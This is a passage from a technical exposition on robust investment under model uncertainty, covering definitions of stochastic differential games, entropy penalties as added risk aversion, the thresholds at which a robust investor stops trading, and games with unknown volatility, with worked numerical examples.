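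Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2012), in *Pathwise strategies for stochastic differential games*, give both players strategies that use only the opponent's actual moves and the path of the state. If both players react instantly, the outcome may not exist. For example, suppose each player can only move left or right at full speed. If the first always copies the second and the second always does the opposite of the first, no pair of moves is consistent with both strategies. Cardaliaguet and Rainer therefore add a small delay to every response. During the first short interval neither player has anything to react to, so their moves are fixed. Those moves determine the moves in the next interval, and so on to the end. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) uses this argument to prove that each pair of delayed strategies leads to exactly one pair of controls.

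With delayed strategies, the game has the same value as under Fleming and Souganidis's definition. A saddle point is easy to define, but no general theorem guarantees that one exists, because the ideal reaction usually has no delay. According to *A probabilistic representation for the value of zero-sum differential games* (2016), the original construction relied on the continuum hypothesis, or a weaker assumption of the same kind, to define a stochastic integral along a single path. No such assumption is needed if players hold their actions constant for short periods.

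Sîrbu (2013) builds a definition on that idea in *Stochastic Perron's method and elementary strategies for zero-sum differential games*. Both players see only the state. Each acts at a finite number of times, which may depend on the path so far. At each of these times the player chooses an action based on the path up to then and holds it until the next. Sîrbu finds these elementary strategies easier to justify than delayed ones. In practice a trader can act only now and then, but she uses the latest prices when she does. Two elementary strategies always determine a unique path, because the state equation can be solved one interval at a time. The lower and upper values solve the max-min and min-max equations, so the game has a value if the Isaacs condition holds.

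In the weak formulation, which Pham and Zhang use, the players choose the probability distribution of the state instead of acting on a given noise path. A pair of feedback rules is acceptable if there is a probability model under which the state moves as the rules prescribe, even if its path can't be computed from the noise. When the players control only the drift, Girsanov's theorem supplies such a model directly, and Hamadène and Lepeltier's theorem gives exact saddle points. When the players also control volatility, Pham and Zhang restrict them to finitely many actions that change on fixed dates, and obtain a value and approximate saddle points, from which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. Possamaï and colleagues drop this restriction and obtain exact saddle points if the HJBI equation has a regular enough solution, its Hamiltonian has a saddle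 point at each moment, and the resulting pair of rules is acceptable. Barlow's target then causes no difficulty, since the matched process only needs to have a distribution.

| Formulation | What the players see | Value, if the Isaacs condition holds | Saddle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop controls | The noise | May not exist | None where the value fails |
| Strategy against control | One player sees the other's control as it unfolds | Exists | No natural definition |
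| Delayed strategies | The state and the opponent's past moves, after a lag | Exists | Defined, but not known to exist in general |
| Elementary feedback strategies | The state, at a finite number of moments | Exists | Approximate |
| Weak formulation, simple rules | The state | Exists | Approximate, or exact if only the drift is controlled |
| Weak formulation, general rules | The state | Exists under stricter conditions | Exact if the HJBI equation has a regular enough solution |

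All the existence results also need the HJBI equation to have a unique solution, and Sîrbu proves uniqueness for his game. The last three rows are the natural ones for an investor, because she sees prices and her own wealth but neither the noise nor the drift distortion. If the stock rises 1.3% in a day, she cannot tell how much of the rise came from drift.

### Why the investor's problem is half a game

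All of these definitions assume that both players have a goal. Sîrbu (2014), in *A note on the strong formulation of stochastic control problems*, argues that control under model uncertainty is a different problem and should have its own definition, although the two look the same when written down. The model chooser, which he calls nature, has no payoff to minimise and so no reason to watch the investor or respond to her. The investor wants protection because the true model might be one that, as Sîrbu writes, "just happens" to be bad for her.

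On these grounds he rejects two readings based on Elliott and Kalton's strategies. The first gives the strategy to the investor, who then sees the drift distortion as it occurs. This would remove much of the uncertainty that the problem is about. In the running example, the excess return may lie anywhere from 4% to 8%. An investor who could see that it was 8% would hold w = 2 and earn 8% a year above the bank rate, whereas the robust holding of w = 1 earns 6%. Real investors cannot see the excess return, and an observer with 25 years of prices who has to say whether it was 4% or 8% will be wrong about 31% of the time. The second reading gives the strategy to nature, which would then have to observe the investor's actions and act against her. It also gives the investor an open-loop control, so she would need to see the noise.

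Sîrbu instead lets the investor use elementary feedback strategies, while nature picks any open-loop control. Nature's choices may depend on the noise and on other information that the investor lacks, such as news that never reaches her, but not on the future of the noise. The problem is then

V = max over feedback strategies of [ min over open-loop controls of E U(X_T) ].

It has only this half. Nobody asks what nature could guarantee by announcing its choice first, because nature is not trying to guarantee anything.

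His main theorem states that V equals the lower value of the symmetric game, in which an intelligent opponent sees the state and plays elementary feedback strategies to hurt the investor. V also does not depend on any extra information nature has.

One half of the proof shows that V is at most the lower value. With the investor's strategy fixed, any feedback rule that an opponent might use produces a path of distortions that nature could choose directly as an open-loop control, so nature has at least as many options as the opponent.

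For the other half, Sîrbu considers functions of time and the state that do not exceed the payoff at time T and that the investor can keep from falling on average, whatever open-loop control nature picks. The investor can guarantee the expected utility each function gives, so each lies at or below V. Let F be their supremum. If F were too low to satisfy the max-min equation at some point, the investor could choose an action that made a slightly higher function rise on average near that point, against every value of phi. She could then guarantee the higher function too, which contradicts the definition of F. So F satisfies one of the two conditions for a viscosity solution, and by a comparison theorem it lies at or above the lower value. Since F is at most V and V is at most the lower value, all three are equal.

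Nature's information doesn't matter because the investor's action has to work against every phi at each instant, however nature chooses it. In the pursuit game, the evader corresponds to the investor and the pursuer to nature. An evader who always heads away keeps the average rate of change of D² at 2 or more against any drift, even one based on secret information, so it still guarantees a payoff of at least 8. The guarantee does depend on the information of the player who wants it. If the roles are reversed, a pursuer who sees the positions holds the payoff to 8, whatever the evader knows, but a pursuer who commits to an open-loop plan faces at least 16.

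An investor can therefore solve the HJBI equation as if an opponent were observing her and responding with the worst drift, and interpret the solution as her best guarantee even when the drift is wrong only by chance. The opponent is a device for finding the minimum. This interpretation applies to the lower value. If the Isaacs condition fails and the upper value is higher, the upper value applies to an investor who can respond to each distortion as it occurs, which this investor cannot do.

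The worst case is no less severe under this theorem. An open-loop control can depend on the noise, and the noise together with the investor's strategy determines her wealth, so nature can follow her position as closely as an enemy would. Sîrbu shows that the worst case can arise without any intent to harm the investor, which leaves open whether she should plan for it.

### A simple strategy is enough

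A companion paper, *Asymptotic Perron's method and simple Markov strategies in stochastic games and control* (Sîrbu, 2014), makes the guarantee more practical by restricting the investor to a fixed calendar. On each date she chooses an action from the current state alone and holds it until the next date. If the dates are close enough together, she comes within any chosen tolerance of V against every open-loop control, and the same calendar works for all starting states up to a given size. When the state is her wealth and w is her control, holding an action means keeping the fraction w constant, so she still has to trade between dates.

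The paper also identifies a game that matches the robust problem. Both players see the state, and the model chooser also sees the investor's current action and may react to it at once. This game has value V even if the Isaacs condition fails. The extra information is realistic for a worst case, because the worst drift depends on whether the investor holds the stock or has sold it short. The game could have no value if the investor instead used open-loop controls and the model chooser used Elliott and Kalton's strategies, as an example like Buckdahn's shows.

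### What the equality assumes

Sîrbu's theorem requires that both players choose from closed and bounded sets, that the payoff is bounded and continuous, and that the drift and volatility of the state vary continuously, change at a limited rate as the state changes, and grow at most in proportion to it. The bound |phi| ≤ a satisfies the condition on phi, and limiting w to a range such as −5 to 5 satisfies the condition on the investor's choices. Log and power utility are unbounded, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

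For the log investor, the earlier check of the saddle point replaces the theorem. The check works for each value of phi separately, so phi can depend on anything, as long as the remaining noise still averages zero given everything nature knows. Nature therefore gains nothing from its extra information. The verification argument for power utility in the previous section works the same way, because its inequality also holds for each value of phi separately.

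The theorem also assumes that the investor observes the whole state. If expected returns depend on something she cannot see, such as the mood of other investors, the theorem does not cover her problem unless she can replace that quantity with an estimate computed from prices. Nature must also be free to choose any permitted phi at each instant, regardless of its earlier choices. Any limit on how quickly the model may change violates this condition. So does a relative-entropy ball, because a large distortion this year reduces the distortion allowed in later years.

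## Relative entropy, higher risk aversion and the point where trading stops

A relative-entropy ball limits the total entropy the model chooser can use, so the players have to track how much is left. If the model chooser instead incurs a penalty theta for each unit of entropy, past distortions stop mattering and the minimum over models has a short formula, which turns the game into an ordinary investment problem for a more risk-averse investor. An investor who uses a ball or a bound, by contrast, stops trading once her doubt exceeds a certain level.

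### The worst model under an entropy penalty

Fix the investor's strategy, so that her final utility U is a random number, and write E_0 for the average under the reference model. The formula is

min over P of [ E_P U + theta × relative entropy of P ] = −theta × ln E_0[ exp(−U/theta) ].

The proof starts with a guess for the worst model, P*. This model multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by exp(−U/theta)/D, where D = E_0[exp(−U/theta)] makes the new probabilities add up to one. Outcomes with low utility become more likely. The log-likelihood ratio of P* against the reference model is −U/theta − ln D.

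Now take any other model P. Its relative entropy against P* is the average, under P, of its own log-likelihood ratio minus that of P*:

entropy of P against P* = (relative entropy of P) + E_P U/theta + ln D.

Multiplying by theta and rearranging gives

E_P U + theta × (relative entropy of P) = −theta × ln D + theta × (entropy of P against P*).

The left side is what the model chooser minimises. Only the last term on the right depends on P, and it is zero at P* and positive everywhere else. So P* is the only minimiser, and the minimum is −theta × ln D. The proof requires D to be finite, a condition that failed earlier for power utility with gamma = 3.

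Suppose a bet adds 0.2 to the investor's utility or subtracts 0.2, with even odds. At theta = 2, her chance of winning falls from 50% to 45% under the worst-case model, and the bet is worth −0.01 to her. At theta = 0.2, the chance falls to 12% and the bet is worth −0.087. As theta approaches zero, the bet's value approaches −0.2, the change in utility from a certain loss.

This formula is the Gibbs, or Donsker–Varadhan, variational principle. It also works in the other direction. In *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty*, Delarue and Lavigne (2026) start from someone who minimises the average of an exponential cost without considering model uncertainty, and observe that this problem is equivalent to a game against Nature with an entropy penalty.

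### Doubt as extra risk aversion

For a log investor, U = ln X and exp(−U/theta) = X^(−1/theta). She therefore maximises

−theta × ln E_0[ X^(−1/theta) ].

This is the logarithm of a certainty equivalent, the sure amount of wealth that an investor with power utility and risk aversion gamma = 1 + 1/theta would accept in place of X. A log investor with an entropy penalty therefore ranks all strategies exactly as a more risk-averse investor who trusts the reference model does. At theta = 2, gamma is 1.5. Merton's rule then gives w = 0.06/(1.5 × 0.04) = 1, and the portfolio is worth as much to the investor as a sure return of 3% a year above the bank rate. Both the weight and the return agree with the saddle point of the penalised game.

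This argument holds however prices move, because the formula applies to any distribution of final wealth. Aboussalah likewise states that a fixed entropy penalty acts like a risk aversion of 1 + 1/theta in every kind of market in his setting.

Other utility functions need one more step. Øksendal and Sulem let the investor consume along the way and allow prices to jump. When the penalty is relative entropy, their reduction theorem turns the robust problem into an ordinary one, under the reference model, with a different utility function. If only final wealth matters, the new function follows from the formula above:

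W(x) = −exp(−U(x)/theta).

The Arrow–Pratt index, −U″/U′, measures how much an investor dislikes small bets of a fixed dollar size. Differentiating W twice gives

−W″/W′ = −U″/U′ + U′/theta.

Since U′ is positive, an entropy penalty always raises risk aversion. For a risk-averse investor, the increase is largest at low wealth, where an extra dollar adds the most utility.

Under power utility, relative risk aversion (the index multiplied by wealth) becomes gamma + x^(1 − gamma)/theta. With gamma = 3 and theta = 2, it is 3.5 at a wealth of 1, 3.005 at a wealth of 10, and 53 at a wealth of 0.1. Model uncertainty therefore has little effect on a rich investor but makes a poor one invest very little. The result also depends on the unit of account, so an investor who switches from dollars to thousands of dollars has to change theta to keep the same portfolio. Log utility is the exception because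 its extra term is 1/theta at every level of wealth.

### Hansen and Sargent's preferences, and Maenhout's rule

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, with several co-authors, brought the ball and the penalty into economics. *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice* (Pathak, 2002) describes both versions for a person who consumes forever. Constraint preferences correspond to the ball, with a limit eta on lifetime relative entropy, and multiplier preferences correspond to the penalty. Both discount future entropy, so a distortion ten years from now counts for less than the same distortion today.

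Multiplier preferences are easier to work with because value today depends only on today's consumption, this period's entropy and value tomorrow. Constraint preferences also require tracking how much entropy remains. For a given eta, no theta makes the two kinds of preferences rank all plans alike, so the entropy ball and the penalty match only at the optimum.

The drawback of multiplier preferences is the one that appeared above. Unless utility is logarithmic, doubling everybody's stakes can reverse a ranking. Economists call preferences without this defect homothetic, and closed-form portfolio rules usually need them. In 2001 Pascal Maenhout proposed a repair, which the Hamiltonian of the power-utility investor makes easy to follow. With a price theta on entropy, the model chooser minimises

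x·w·s·phi·V_x + theta·phi²/2,

so phi = −x·w·s·V_x/theta. Putting this back, and supposing that the value V has the power form, leaves the investor with

x·V_x × [ w·b − (gamma + x·V_x/theta)·w²s²/2 ].

The expression in round brackets is her effective risk aversion. If theta is constant, x·V_x/theta changes with wealth, and V cannot keep the power form. Maenhout therefore made the price itself vary, setting theta = x·V_x/k for a constant k. The wealth term cancels, and the best holding is

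w = b/((gamma + k)·s²).

Most papers write theta for k, but here theta remains the penalty per unit of entropy. With gamma = 3 and k = 0.5, the investor holds 0.43 of her wealth in the stock instead of 0.5. Her worst-case model has phi = −k·w·s = −0.043, which gives the stock an excess return of 5.1%.

Pathak calls this transformation "poorly motivated". A constant theta can be justified as the multiplier on a limit to entropy, which connects the penalty to the worst-case rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler. He argues that this connection is lost once theta depends on the value function, and that the penalty then varies with how well off the investor is only because this makes the equations solvable. He makes the same criticism of later work that uses the transformation, by Raman Uppal and Tan Wang and by Jun Liu, Jun Pan and Tan Wang. He then derives comparable closed-form rules from a model that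 limits the distortion at every instant, as Chen and Epstein do, and reports that the intuition is similar but the portfolios respond differently to changes in the market.

The criticism does not apply to a log investor, because her x·V_x equals 1, which makes Maenhout's coefficient on relative entropy constant and k equal to 1/theta. It does apply when gamma = 3. The rule is still a convenient summary of cautious behaviour, but one cannot infer from k which models the investor considers plausible without first working out the distortion it implies in the particular market.

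### Three descriptions of the same holding

In the running example, three investors all hold w = 1, so an observer could not tell them apart by their portfolios in this market. The first has log utility and a bound a = 0.1 on the drift distortion, so she invests as if the excess return were 4%. The second has log utility and an entropy penalty with theta = 2, or k = 0.5. The third does not doubt the model and has a risk aversion of 1.5.

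In a different market they separate:

| Excess return b | Volatility s | Bound a = 0.1 | Penalty k = 0.5 | No doubt, risk aversion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12% | 20% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 20% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two columns always agree, as the formula requires. The investor with the bound holds more stock than the investors in those columns when the Sharpe ratio is high and less when it is low, and she holds none at a Sharpe ratio of 0.1.

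The difference comes from how much each one reduces the growth rate of a small position. A bound takes off a·s·w, in proportion to the holding. At b = 2%, an investor who puts 1% of her wealth in the stock expects to gain 0.02 percentage points a year, and the bound takes away exactly 0.02, leaving nothing to compensate for the risk. A penalty takes off w²s²/(2·theta), which is proportional to the square of the holding and is 0.0001 points for the same position. A small enough position is therefore worth holding however small the excess return, and an investor with an entropy penalty stops trading only when the excess return is zero.

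A ball behaves like a bound. One can see this from the formula for the penalty, because the worst case over a ball of radius eta is the largest value, over all theta, of

−theta × ln E_0[ exp(−U/theta) ] − theta × eta.

The multiplier theta now comes from solving the problem rather than from the investor's preferences. For a log investor with a constant holding w over T years, the value is largest at theta = w·s/a, where a = √(2·eta/T). As the holding shrinks, theta shrinks with it but the distortion stays the same, so the ball can drive the holding to zero, which the fixed penalty cannot do.

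### Why trading stops

Suppose the model set contains a pricing measure Q, under which every traded asset earns the risk-free rate in expectation. Under Q no strategy has an expected final wealth above that of the bank account, because every trade is at best a fair bet. The investor is risk-averse, so a fair bet gives her at most the utility of its average. No strategy therefore has an expected utility under Q above that of the bank account. Money in the bank, meanwhile, gives the same utility under every model in the set. The guarantee of any risky strategy is at most its result under Q, which is no better than the guarantee of the bank account. (The argument takes the interest rate as known.)

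The converse holds too, at least in a market with one trading date and finitely many outcomes. If a closed, bounded and convex model set contains no pricing measure, some portfolio has a positive expected excess return under every model in the set. A small enough position in it raises the guarantee, since the expected gain grows in proportion to the position and the cost of risk only with its square. Aboussalah shows that the investor in such a market holds risky assets exactly when the set contains no pricing measure. (A pricing measure that gives some outcomes probability zero also counts here.)

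The running example has only one pricing measure, with phi = −0.3, which reduces the excess return from 6% to zero. An investor whose bound a is 0.3 or more keeps all her money in the bank. If a is 0.4, the model chooser could also choose phi = −0.4, which makes the excess return −2%. That model is as bad as any other for an investor who holds no stock, but it is not part of the saddle point because she would do better to sell the stock short if it were the true model. At w = −0.5 her growth rate would be 0.5% a year above the bank rate. Holding no stock is her best reply only at phi = −0.3, so this is the saddle model for every a of 0.3 or more.

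With a relative-entropy ball, trading stops when the radius reaches eta_0, the smallest relative entropy of any pricing measure against the reference model. In the running example, phi = −0.3 adds 0.045 of relative entropy a year, so eta_0 is 1.125 over 25 years. The bound of 0.1 corresponds to a ball of radius 0.125, one ninth of eta_0.

### The threshold in continuous time

Aboussalah has two sets of results, and they rest on different assumptions. The first set concerns the standard continuous-time market, with a constant drift, a known volatility and a log investor who doubts only the drift. Economists call it the Black–Scholes market, after the option-pricing model that uses it. Here everything has a closed form. The threshold is eta_0 = SR²·T/2, where SR is the Sharpe ratio. Below it, the investor with a ball of radius eta holds what a trusting investor would hold if her risk aversion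 were

effective risk aversion = 1/(1 − √(eta/eta_0)),

and her guaranteed log growth over the whole period is (√eta_0 − √eta)². With eta/eta_0 = 1/9, the first formula gives 1.5 and the second gives 0.5 over 25 years, or 2% a year, as in the game with the bound.

Guaranteed growth falls fastest when the ball is small. A ball with 1% of the threshold radius eta_0 lowers it by 19%, from 4.5% a year to about 3.6%. The rate at which the guarantee falls as the radius grows is infinite at a radius of zero and declines to zero at the threshold. At a radius of one ninth of eta_0, the rate is 2, which is the value of theta in the matching penalty.

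These formulas become more useful once the investor has a reason for choosing the radius. Suppose she estimates the drift from n years of prices and wants protection against every constant drift within z standard errors of her estimate. Let tau = SR·√n be the t-statistic of the mean excess return, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds zero. Then eta/eta_0 = (z/tau)², and

effective risk aversion = tau/(tau − z).

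If tau is z or less, she holds no stock. In the running example, 25 years of data give tau = 1.5. With z = 1, her effective risk aversion is 3 and she holds half her wealth in the stock. With z = 1.96, the usual 95% interval, she holds none until she has the 43 years of data that the 95% test requires. With 100 years of data at the same Sharpe ratio and z = 1.96, tau is 3, her effective risk aversion is 2.9 and she holds 52% of her wealth in the stock.

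Aboussalah applies the rule to US stock returns from July 1926 to September 2026, which have a Sharpe ratio of 0.454:

| Sample | Interval | Effective risk aversion | Holding without doubt | Robust holding | No stock with this many years or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2026 | 95% | 1.76 | 2.47 | 1.41 | 18.66 |
| 1926–2026 | one standard error | 1.28 | 2.47 | 1.93 | 4.86 |
| 1990–2026 | 95% | 2.22 | 3.87 | 1.75 | 11.1 |

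The figure of 18.66 years depends on the assumption that a shorter record would have shown the same Sharpe ratio. With a century of data, an investor who allows for the whole confidence interval still holds a large position in stocks, though it is more than 40% smaller than that of a log investor who treats the average return in the data as the true one. The figure of 1.76 is uncertain. It rises to 1.86 after an adjustment for correlation between months, and it ranges from 1.43 to 4.15 over the 95% interval for tau. The calculation also treats returns as independent draws from the same distribution for a hundred years.

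### The threshold in a one-period market

The second set of results covers a market with one trading date and finitely many outcomes, which may be incomplete, so that many pricing measures fit the traded prices. The threshold eta_0 is then determined by the pricing measure closest to the reference model in relative entropy. Aboussalah proves that every investor whose utility is smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave stops holding risky assets at the same radius, however risk-averse she is. This follows from the fair-bets argument above, which uses no property of utility except concavity.

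With log utility, each radius eta below the threshold eta_0 corresponds to exactly one effective risk aversion, which rises from 1 to infinity as eta rises from zero to eta_0. The robust portfolio is the one that an investor with that risk aversion would choose if they trusted the reference model. There is no simple formula for the correspondence, and the same radius translates into a different risk aversion if the reference model, the traded assets or the horizon changes.

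The one-period results also apply to a claim that does not yet trade. Below the threshold, exactly one price leaves the investor unwilling to buy or sell it. Above the threshold there is a range of such prices, because a buyer and a seller fear different models. To estimate the threshold, Aboussalah treats each of the 1,203 months since July 1926 as an equally likely outcome for the coming month. The threshold is then 0.857% of entropy a month, with a wide 95% interval from 0.22% to 1.96%. A radius that matches a 95% interval for the mean return is 0.186 of the threshold. At that radius the effective risk aversion is 1.79 and the investor holds 1.32 times her wealth in stocks, compared with 2.25 times if she had no doubt about the model. These figures are close to the Black–Scholes ones, although the calculation does not assume normal returns.

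At the same radius, her price for a one-month put option that pays off if the market falls more than 5% is 0.613% of the forward price (the price agreed today for delivery in a month). If she trusted her model, it would be 0.632%. Doubt makes crash insurance slightly less valuable to her because she has already reduced her stock position, whereas a log investor who trusts the model borrows heavily to buy stocks and is badly hurt by a crash. At one and a half times the threshold there is no longer a single price, and the doubting investor would neither buy nor sell the option at any price between 0.450% and 0.754%.

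All of this depends on how the radius is chosen. The usual formula for a ball that contains the whole true distribution, not just its mean, gives a radius 62 times the threshold, so nobody would hold stocks. But that formula needs many observations of each possible outcome, and here there is only one of each.

### When nothing limits the model chooser

In a market with a known interest rate, an investor keeps everything in the bank if the opponent can choose the model without limits. That is a best reply only to the pricing measure, phi = −b/s. Zawisza (2018) recounts in *A Note on the Worst Case Approach for a Market* that Øksendal and Sulem proved that, when prices can jump, the investor holds only the bank account and the market's best choice is a pricing measure.

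Deshpande (2015), in *On the Role of Föllmer-Schweizer Minimal Martingale Measure*, reaches a similar result for returns that depend on economic factors. In this game, the market can choose from a broad family of models without penalty. When the factors' noise is independent of the noise in stock prices, the investor should hold only the riskless asset, even if she can sell short. The worst case is then the minimal martingale measure, a pricing measure that removes the excess return from traded assets and leaves unrelated risks unchanged. If the noises are correlated, the result requires a ban on short selling and the assumption that the factors evolve under that same measure.

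Zawisza found an exception to this pattern in a market where the interest rate on the bank account varies at random and tends to return to a long-run level. The investor has power utility, can trade bonds as well as stocks, and faces a model chooser with no limits and no penalty. A saddle point still exists, but she does not keep all her money in the bank, and under the worst-case model the assets do not earn the risk-free rate.

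The explanation lies in her total exposure to the noise, which mattered in the same way when expected returns depended on the economy. A fall in the interest rate reduces what a bank deposit will have earned by time T. With all her money in the bank she is therefore exposed to interest-rate noise, and an unlimited model chooser would exploit that. She has to choose a portfolio that cancels the exposure. When the market consists of one stock, one long-term bond and the bank account, she holds no stock and puts the fraction

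(1 − e^(−kappa(T − t))) / (1 − e^(−kappa(T′ − t)))

of her wealth in the bond, where T′ is the date when the bond matures and kappa is the speed at which the interest rate returns to its long-run level. With kappa = 0.1, ten years to go and a bond that matures in twenty, this is 73%. The rest stays in the bank.

This portfolio copies a bond that matures at time T, so her final wealth is certain under every model. Zawisza notes that the portfolio does not depend on her risk aversion. For an investor who cares only about wealth at time T, the safe asset is that bond, not the bank account. The pricing measure still has a role, in a modified form, because under Zawisza's worst-case model every asset is a fair bet when prices are measured in units of that bond instead of the bank account. So the counterexample refutes the claim that the robust investor holds cash, but not the reason behind it.

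Zawisza also solves the game when the distortion must stay within a closed, bounded and convex set. A saddle point exists again, and the investor can then hold stocks.

### Is robustness only risk aversion under another name?

A log investor with an entropy penalty and an investor who trusts the model and has a risk aversion of 1 + 1/theta rank all strategies the same way in every market. An observer could not tell from their trades, however long the record, which of them doubts the model. This is a strong argument that an economist who already has a parameter for risk aversion doesn't need the theory of robust investment, if that theory changes only how the investor's choices are interpreted.

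For the entropy penalty, given a known reference model, the objection is right about behaviour. The second description adds a way to judge whether the parameter is reasonable. A risk aversion of 10 is hard to assess by itself. Read as doubt, in the running example, it means that a log investor treats her estimate of a 6% excess return as if it were 0.6%, since phi = −0.3 × (1 − 1/10) = −0.27. An observer choosing between those two models from 100 years of prices would be wrong only 9% of the time, so that much doubt is hard to defend with a century of data. With a risk aversion of 1.5, the investor treats the 6% as 4%, and the same observer would be wrong 31% of the time. As Aboussalah notes, Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent used this reading in 2009 to reinterpret a large risk aversion as a moderate amount of doubt.

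Calibration of this kind shows that an investor could reasonably doubt her model, but not that she does. Showing that she does requires situations in which model doubt and higher risk aversion predict different choices. Several such situations arise when the model chooser faces a bound or a ball.

Robustness differs from ordinary risk aversion in that its effect depends on the length of the record. Under tau/(tau − z), effective risk aversion falls towards 1 as data accumulate. It is 2.9 after a century in the running example and would be 1.3 after a thousand years, whereas ordinary risk aversion would not change with more price data. Robustness can also take the investor out of the market. An investor with constant relative risk aversion who trusts her model holds some stock whenever the excess return is positive, however risk-averse she is, but the robust investor with a ball holds none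 once her doubt reaches the threshold.

An investor can also doubt her estimates for some risks and trust them for others. Suppose two stocks have independent noise, and both have an estimated excess return of 6% and a volatility of 20%. A log investor who trusts her estimate for the first and allows a distortion of up to 0.1 for the second holds 1.5 times her wealth in the first and 1.0 times in the second. Risk aversion alone can't explain the difference, because an investor who trusted both estimates would hold the same amount of each stock at any level of risk aversion. Ellsberg's urns are the simplest test that separates doubt from risk aversion in this way.

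With correlated stocks, robustness can even increase the total amount invested. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, find that the robust investor's total holding of risky assets can exceed the holding under Merton's rule, and that with two risky assets a larger holding of one goes with a smaller holding of the other. Suppose stock A has an excess return of 12% and a volatility of 40%, stock B has 6% and 20%, and their correlation is 0.6. A log investor who trusts these estimates holds 0.47 of her wealth in A and 0.94 in B, or 1.41 in total. If she doubts A's excess return and allows it to be as low as 10%, she cuts A to 0.27 and raises B to 1.17, for a total of 1.45. The two stocks share some of their risk, so holding less of A leaves room for more of B. Higher risk aversion would instead have reduced both holdings by the same proportion.

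Delarue and Lavigne point out that, even with an entropy penalty, risk aversion and doubt about the model differ when many investors interact. In their games each player's payoff depends on how the whole population does, as when a fund manager wants to beat the average fund. If the players are only averse to risk, each computes that average under the reference model. If they doubt the model, it is natural to compute it under the worst-case model, where the others do badly as well. The two assumptions lead to different equilibrium conditions. Delarue and Lavigne regard the first as inconsistent, because a player would then fear bad luck for herself while expecting none for the others.

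Market prices offer a further test, though so far a weak one. The VIX index measures the volatility implied by stock-option prices, and its square gives the price of a claim that pays off when stocks do badly. With monthly returns since 1990 as the reference model, Aboussalah finds that the average price of this claim is 60% above the highest price that any log investor with doubt below the threshold would accept as fair. Below the threshold, doubt and risk aversion give the same prices, so no investor who trusts the model and has a risk aversion of 1 or more would accept it either. A log investor would accept the price only with doubt at about five times the threshold, and would then own no stocks. But with returns since 1926 as the reference model, the gap shrinks to 13% and is no longer statistically significant, and with the post-1990 returns adjusted to match daily volatility, it is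 17%. The test also compares an average of many prices with one unchanging model, so ignoring changes in volatility could produce the same gap.

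## Unknown volatility and games without a saddle point

In every game so far, the investor knew the stock's volatility. She can measure past volatility well, but it changes over time. An investor who estimates 20% from recent prices may reasonably allow for a volatility between 15% and 25% in the years ahead. If the model chooser picks the volatility as well as the drift, Girsanov's theorem no longer helps, and in some markets the game has no saddle point.

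### Models that rule out each other's paths

If a year is divided into ever shorter steps, the sum of the stock's squared percentage changes approaches 0.04 when the volatility is 20% and 0.0625 when it is 25%, whatever the drift. Paths on which the sum approaches 0.04 have probability one under the first model and zero under the second. Mathematicians call such models mutually singular. When only the drift is uncertain, the investor can compute her payoff under any model by reweighting the paths of the reference model. Reweighting fails when the volatility is uncertain, because no weight can turn a probability of zero into a probability of one. Epstein and Ji (2011), in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, describe the investor's models as priors that differ on which scenarios are possible.

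*Occupation Times at a Moving Interface and Sharp Yosida Rates* (2026) calls a set of models dominated if there is one probability model whose impossible events are impossible under every model in the set. The reference model dominates all models that change only the drift. Even when two models are mutually singular, their average dominates both. But a band of volatilities contains uncountably many mutually singular models, and no single model can give positive probability to the paths of each. According to *Projective functions* (2025), the earliest literature assumed a dominated set, which excludes unknown volatility, and recent work has moved to sets without a dominating model.

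Relative entropy also fails here. If the reference volatility is 20% and the model chooser raises it to 25%, each observed price change adds 0.058 to the entropy. One month of daily prices adds 1.2, about as much as a century of prices adds when the excess return falls from 6% to 3%. With continuous observation the total is infinite, so an entropy penalty would forbid any change in volatility. Dividing the entropy by the number of observations gives a finite measure, the specific relative entropy, introduced by Nina Gantert. Backhoff and Zhang (2026), in *Reciprocal Specific Relative Entropy between Continuous Martingales*, study a related measure, which they obtain as a rescaled limit of the relative entropy between simple tree models of prices. They apply it to prediction markets, where a price must end at 0 or 1. The price model closest to Brownian motion by their measure is the Wright–Fisher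 diffusion, which geneticists use to describe how common a gene is in a population.

### What replaces the change of measure

Without a common reference model, the usual approach is to reason under each model separately and then combine the results, as *P-Sensitive Functions and Localizations* (2026) describes. A statement about prices must hold quasi-surely, meaning with probability one under every model in the set.

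Matoussi, Possamaï and Zhou (2012), in *Robust Utility Maximization in Non-dominated Models with 2BSDEs*, solve the investor's problem with a second-order BSDE, a single backward equation that must hold under all the models at once. To make this possible, the equation has an extra term for each model, which never decreases over time and measures how far that model is from being the worst. These terms must be as small as possible, meaning that at every date, whatever has happened so far, some continuation of the model brings the expected further growth as close to zero as one likes. The starting value of the solution is the investor's worst-case utility. *2BSDE with uncertain horizon and application to stochastic control in erratic environments* (2025) extends the method to problems that end at an uncertain date, with "Nature" choosing the worst volatility.

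Shige Peng's G-expectation is a related approach that replaces the ordinary average with the highest average over all models with volatility in the band. Suppose a stock has no drift and a volatility between 15% and 25%. The highest average of its squared yearly change is about 0.0625. The highest average of minus that square is −0.0225, because the lowest volatility now gives the highest average. The ordinary averages of a quantity and its negative add up to zero, but these two add up to 0.04. The theory therefore needs its own versions of Brownian motion and Itô's lemma, for averages that are not additive.

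### One stock with unknown drift and volatility

For a log investor with one stock, the game still has a saddle point when the volatility is unknown as well as the drift. Let the excess return b lie between 4% and 8% and the volatility s between 15% and 25%. Her growth rate above the bank rate is still w·b − w²s²/2. For any positive holding w, it is lowest when the drift is lowest and the volatility is highest, at b = 4% and s = 25%. Merton's rule for that model gives w = 0.04/0.0625 = 0.64, which guarantees growth of 1.28% a year above the bank rate. This holding and this model are best replies to each other, so they form a saddle point.

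| Stock fraction w | b = 6%, s = 20% | b = 4%, s = 20% | b = 4%, s = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

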